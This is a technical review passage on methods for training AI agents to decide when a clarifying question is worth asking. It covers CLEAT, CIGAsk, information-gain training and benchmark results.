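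Earlier work trained models on simulated conversations without estimating the value of each question. In STaR-GATE, Andukuri and colleagues (2024) selected questions that made a good personalized response more probable and trained the model on those conversations. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) simulated the turns that would follow a reply and used them to label which replies a model should prefer. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) point out in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that STaR-GATE gives no separate credit to each question, and that simulating future turns yields only a binary signal.

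### The same conversation with and without the question

In October, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, introduced a system that measures the value of a question by trying it. CLEAT trains an agent and a predictor together:

1. A simulated user has a hidden goal, and the conversation has reached a certain point. A fixed procedure lists up to six things the agent could ask about, such as a budget or a travel date.
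2. The agent finishes the task twice from that point without an added question. It may still ask questions of its own.
3. The system puts one of the listed questions to the user, adds the answer to the conversation, and lets the agent finish the task. It does this twice for one question and once for another.
4. For each of these questions, the system subtracts the average score without it from the average score with it.
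5. The predictor learns to estimate this difference from the conversation and the question. It never sees the hidden goal.

For question $q$ at conversation history $h$, the training label is

$$\hat g(h,q)=\bar U_{\text{ask }q}-\bar U_{\text{proceed}},$$

where each $\bar U$ is an average score. Huang and colleagues call the expected difference the residual query value, because it counts only what the question adds to anything the agent would have found out by itself.

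Suppose an agent archives the old reports unless it learns that the user wants them all deleted. If the hidden user wants them all deleted, asking "Do you need any of them kept?" raises the score from 6 to 10, so the label is 4. If the user wants the reports archived, or only the duplicates deleted, the agent archives either way and the label is 0. Half of all users want everything deleted, so the labels average 2.0, which is the VOI from the first section. With a penalty of 1 for asking, the labels become 3 and −1, and they average 1.0, the net VOI. The predictor can't distinguish these users before the answer, so minimizing its squared error moves its prediction towards the average label.

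Individual labels are very noisy. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time whether or not it asks the question, a label from two runs with the question and two without has a standard error of 0.5. One such label can't show that a question raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, so the predictor has to learn from many similar conversations.

### Why the label depends on the agent

Classical VOI assumes that the agent takes the best available action both before and after the answer, whereas CLEAT's labels record what the agent actually does. The table shows how much the question about keeping reports is worth to five agents, before any penalty for asking.

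| Agent | Value without the added question | Value with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives by default and uses the answer well | 7.4 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| Archives whatever the user answers | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Would have asked the same question anyway | 9.4 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Deletes everything by default but uses the answer well | −5.0 | 9.4 | 14.4 |
| Archives by default but deletes everything after any answer | 7.4 | −5.0 | −12.4 |

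The fourth agent gains far more than 2.6, the value of perfect information for an optimal agent, because the question prevents a mistake an optimal agent would not make. The last agent does worse when it asks, even if there is no penalty for asking.

These differences change during training. If the fourth agent learns to archive by default, the value of the question falls from 14.4 to 2.0. If the second learns to use the answer, the value rises from 0 to 2.0. A predictor trained only on the original agent would be wrong in both cases, so Huang and colleagues update it with new labels after every batch of simulations, and once more when the agent's training has finished.

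### Choosing which questions to simulate

Five runs per conversation can test only two questions. CLEAT draws one of them with probability proportional to

$$p(q\mid h)\,e^{f(h,q)},$$

where $f$ is the predictor's current estimate and $p$ is mostly the agent's own preference among the questions, with a 20% share spread evenly over the list. It draws the other question from $p$ alone, which gives questions that the predictor undervalues a chance to prove useful.

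The agent learns from the same runs by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. CLEAT compares each run's score with the average score of the runs without the added question. The sampler tests promising questions more often than the agent would ask them, so the system reduces their weight to correct for this. For example, a question that the agent would ask 10% of the time but the sampler tests 50% of the time gets a weight of 0.2.

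One training run uses at most 10,000 simulated continuations. The predictor has about 0.67 million trainable parameters on top of a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. When the agent is in use, a program asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise the agent continues without asking. Taking the highest of up to six predictions can still introduce the upward bias described earlier, even though the labels are unbiased for the questions tested.

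### Results on four benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT in ten settings. UserGym contains travel booking, a riddle game called Turtle, a version of 20 Questions called Telepathy, and a task of recovering a user's missing intentions. τ²-Bench consists of customer-service tasks. IN3 tests whether an agent recognizes vague instructions, and AskBench contains requests with missing information or false premises.

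One of the baselines, VoI-Gate, adapts the method of Dong and colleagues. At each turn, the agent predicts its chance of success if it asks first and its chance if it acts directly. It asks when asking raises the predicted chance by more than a tuned threshold.

| Setting | Untrained agent | VoI-Gate | Best baseline | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserGym Travel | 26.7 | 49.2 | 50.5 | 63.7 |
| UserGym Turtle | 18.0 | 21.2 | 29.0 | 29.8 |
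| UserGym Intention (points, not %) | 185.5 | 198.1 | 200.0 | 209.2 |
| UserGym Telepathy | 49.1 | 39.0 | 54.9 | 57.7 |
| τ²-Bench Airline | 23.8 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 20.9 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 20.0 | 21.2 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| IN3, recognizing vague instructions | 65.7 | 71.9 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| AskBench, missing information | 38.7 | 44.6 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| AskBench, false premises | 57.2 | 57.2 | 60.2 | 61.3 |

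CLEAT had the highest average in every row, but most of its leads were small. On the percentage scales, only its leads on Travel (13.2 points) and IN3 (6.5 points) exceeded 3 points, and many scores varied by 2 or 3 points between training runs. The Travel score partly rewards finding out the user's preferences, and the IN3 score depends on whether the agent asked when it should have, so both give credit for asking. In customer service, where only a completed task counts, CLEAT led by 0.8 to 2.5 points.

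VoI-Gate nearly doubled the untrained agent's score on Travel but lowered it by 10 points on Telepathy. The gate may have failed there because a single question in a game of 20 Questions barely changes the predicted chance of success. VoI-Gate doesn't sample interpretations or simulate answers, so its results are only weak evidence about the full sampled procedure. REVOIR did better than fine-tuned agents in its own tests, but Huang and colleagues did not test it.

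They also removed parts of CLEAT one at a time.

| Version | Travel | Turtle | Airline | Retail | Telecom | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLEAT | 63.7 | 29.8 | 35.0 | 32.5 | 24.9 | 61.3 |
| No predictor at run time | 59.5 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 59.1 |
| Predictor frozen while the agent trains | 61.8 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 23.7 | 59.3 |
| Questions drawn without the predictor | 56.2 | 26.1 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 22.8 | 57.3 |
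| Questions drawn by estimated information gain | 61.0 | 28.5 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 20.8 | 58.0 |

On Travel, the trained agent kept most of its improvement without the predictor, so practising on well-chosen questions accounted for much of the benefit. Freezing the predictor lowered every score by 1.3 to 6.7 points, which supports renewing the labels. Choosing practice questions by information gain gave worse results than choosing them by predicted value in all six settings. On Airline and Telecom, it was also worse than using neither measure, perhaps because informative questions used up turns that the agent needed for the task.

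Part of CLEAT's advantage could have come from its list of possible questions. To check, Huang and colleagues gave the same list and the same number of simulations to an agent they trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. It scored 44.8 on Travel. Comparing runs with and without a question raised the score to 56.2, and letting the predictor choose the questions raised it to 63.7.

Even the full system often left requests unresolved. On AskBench tasks with missing information, it obtained everything it needed in only 35% of cases.

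### Rewarding an informative reply

CIGAsk, which Li, Wu and Meng introduced in September, needs only one version of each conversation. It rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps a frozen language model predict the correct answer:

$$r=0.3\,\log\frac{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{conversation with the reply})}{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{conversation without the reply})}.$$

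In one example, a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. The model asks which period the user means, and the user answers 2019. If this answer raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.4 to 0.9, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.81 and the reward is 0.24. The program limits the logarithm to between −0.5 and 2.0.

CIGAsk's reward scores the reply the agent received, so it differs from EIG, which an agent can calculate before asking. The reward also requires the correct answer, which is available only in training. If the frozen model's probabilities were coherent and the limits were removed, the average logarithm would equal the expected information gain about the final answer. That can differ from the expected gain about what the user meant, because two interpretations may have the same answer.

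It isn't VOI either, because the formula doesn't include the stakes of a wrong answer. As with EIG, doubling the probability of the correct answer always counts the same, whether or not it improves the agent's result.

CIGAsk adds two other rewards. One is for the quality of the final answer. The other uses human annotators' labels of which requests are ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear request. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with the correct answer.

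| Version | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted agent that may ask | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Trained only on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the reward for useful replies | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the reward based on ambiguity labels | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |

The ambiguity labels mostly taught the model when to ask, and the reward for useful replies improved the answers that followed. The model asked for clarification on 26% of clear questions. Only 16% of the questions in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so out of every 100 questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. About 60% of its interruptions would be unnecessary.

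That rate depends heavily on the underlying model. With the same training, Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on 3.1% of clear questions and Zephyr-7B on 4.4%, but both also missed more of the ambiguous ones. Each result comes from a single training run.

Freezing the model that scores questions keeps the reward from changing as the agent learns. When Li and colleagues had the model being trained score its own questions, the answer score fell to 0.607. Replacing GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user cut the rate at which the agent asked about ambiguous questions from 87% to 46%. The smaller simulator's reply was consistent with the user's intention in only one of eight conversations checked, so even a good question often earned no reward.

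### Learning from information gain or a Bayesian teacher

Other researchers train models to ask informative questions without estimating how much those questions improve an outcome. Their results differ on whether the skill carries over to new tasks.

Hartmann and colleagues trained models on 20 Questions, partly with EIG rewards, and in July tested them on MediQ, in which a doctor questions a simulated patient before answering a multiple-choice question. The 7-billion-parameter model became slightly more accurate and committed to a wrong answer less often. The 14-billion-parameter model barely changed.

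*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon et al., October 2026) trained a small model to reason before each question. The reward was based on expected information gain, calculated over a fixed list of 200 animals with answer probabilities from GPT-5, so it did not depend on the small model's own beliefs. The trained model also solved more games about plants, celebrities and countries than the original model did. A version without reasoning got worse on plants. The trained model took 39 seconds per game, compared with 40 minutes for BED-LLM.

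The fixed list can still distort what a model learns. In another experiment, the training list contained only mammals, so "Is it a mammal?" had an EIG of almost zero because the answer was the same for every animal on the list. The trained model found fewer non-mammals than the untrained one did. The missing possibilities harmed what the model learned about the whole category, rather than a single conversation as they would at run time.

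Kriz and colleagues also report gains on MediQ, but with a separate model trained to guess diseases. On specialties outside its training, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.2%, a difference of five cases out of 92, and the error bars overlap.

In November, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) reported much less transfer in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*. Their teacher is a program that updates an explicit belief by approximate Bayesian inference and asks the question with the highest EIG. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate its questions and, in one version, to write out its belief before each question. On tasks like those it had practised, this model worked out hidden logic circuits in 93% of cases, compared with none before training, and its average number of attempts in a word-guessing game fell from 32 to 3.4.

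Writing out the belief mattered most when the agent had to calculate something from the answers. After ten questions about a user's taste in films, a model trained only on the questions recommended the best film 8.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a model that also wrote out its belief. The first model had gathered useful information but failed to use much of it, because an ideal calculation from the same questions and answers would have found the best film 30.5% of the time.

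The researchers then trained models on two of the three tasks and tested them on the third. The table compares the clearest results with those of the other teams.

| Study | Practised on | New task and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues, 7B | 20 Questions | MediQ, accuracy | 46.7% | 47.6% |
| Hartmann and colleagues, 14B | 20 Questions | MediQ, accuracy | 54.1% | 54.2% |
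| Kriz and colleagues | Guessing diseases | MediQ, other specialties, accuracy | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | Travel and Turtle | Telepathy, score | 49.1 | 57.7 |
| Li, Chang and Garcia | Films and words | Circuits, enough information gathered | 45.7% | 4.7% |
| Li, Chang and Garcia | Circuits and words | Films, best film recommended | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Transfer is clearest when the new task resembles the old one. Guessing a disease, for example, is similar to questioning a patient, while recommending films has little in common with testing a circuit. Training on the other tasks made the model worse at circuits. A follow-up test suggested one reason: a model trained to rank questions by EIG on films and words preferred inputs with many 1s, and this preference had no value for circuits. Designers therefore have little reason to trust a model's questions on requests very different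 from those it was trained on unless they test it again.

### When a model encodes a value but doesn't act on it

A model's activations can contain the information needed to choose well even when the model chooses badly. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three models as they moved through a small grid with obstacles and shopped in WebShop. The researchers trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to rank the available actions by value. In WebShop, they estimated each product's value by having the model continue 40 times after clicking on it.

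In the grid, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of states. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In the shop, the probe was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of comparisons, and the reverse happened in 8% to 13%. The probe learned from labelled examples, so its success doesn't prove that the models calculate these values for themselves. But shifting the activations in a direction associated with higher value changed the models' choices, and raised the shopping reward of the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 0.358 to 0.452.

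Luo and colleagues studied moves and clicks rather than clarifying questions. If the same gap exists for questions, a model trained to recognize a valuable question may still not ask it. CLEAT allows for this by having a predictor read the activations of a frozen model and a separate program act on the prediction. When the trained agent made the choice instead, the score fell in all six settings, by up to 6.1 points.

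### Cheaper decisions, fixed assumptions

Training soon saves computation for an agent that handles many similar requests. If each of CLEAT's 10,000 simulated continuations takes ten model calls, the total is 100,000 calls, about as many as REVOIR would use for 320 decisions. Updating the agent takes more computation, but each decision afterwards takes very little.

The labels also avoid some errors of the sampled calculation. They reflect everything that happens until the task ends, including later questions, which the sampled calculation ignores. In the earlier example of the meeting with Priya, with a penalty of 1 per question, asking where the user will be has a label of 2 if the agent then asks about Priya and −1 if it doesn't. When a program checks the finished task, the labels also don't depend on a language model's guess about how well an action would turn out.

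But the outcomes come from simulated conversations. CLEAT used one language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to play the users and judge the answers in both training and testing. Simulated users tend to be clearer and more cooperative than people. Real conversations can't directly replace simulated ones, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without being asked a question. A live service could ask a random half of its users the question, but differences between users would add noise to the comparison.

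The predictor may still undervalue questions that prevent rare disasters. Suppose an agent deletes old reports by default, and 2% of users need them for an audit. With the earlier utilities, asking about an audit has a label of 406 for those users and 0 for everyone else, for an average of about 8. CLEAT fits its predictor to one batch of 16 conversations at a time. Even if all 16 were requests of this kind, there would be a 72% chance that none involved an audit, in which case every label for the question would be 0. The final refresh also uses only 16 conversations, so it could train the predictor to assign the question a value near 0 just before the agent is deployed.

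Training also fixes the penalty for taking up the user's time. CLEAT subtracts a penalty for each question only if the benchmark specifies one, and CIGAsk's training includes a penalty of 0.3 for asking about a clear request. An agent that calculates VOI at run time can immediately use a higher penalty for a busy user. With CLEAT, a designer could require the predicted value to exceed the new penalty instead of zero, but this would be wrong whenever asking now saves the agent from asking later. If the designer had recorded the number of questions in every simulated run, they could recalculate the labels without new simulations, but the agent's own habit of asking would still reflect the old penalty until they retrained it.
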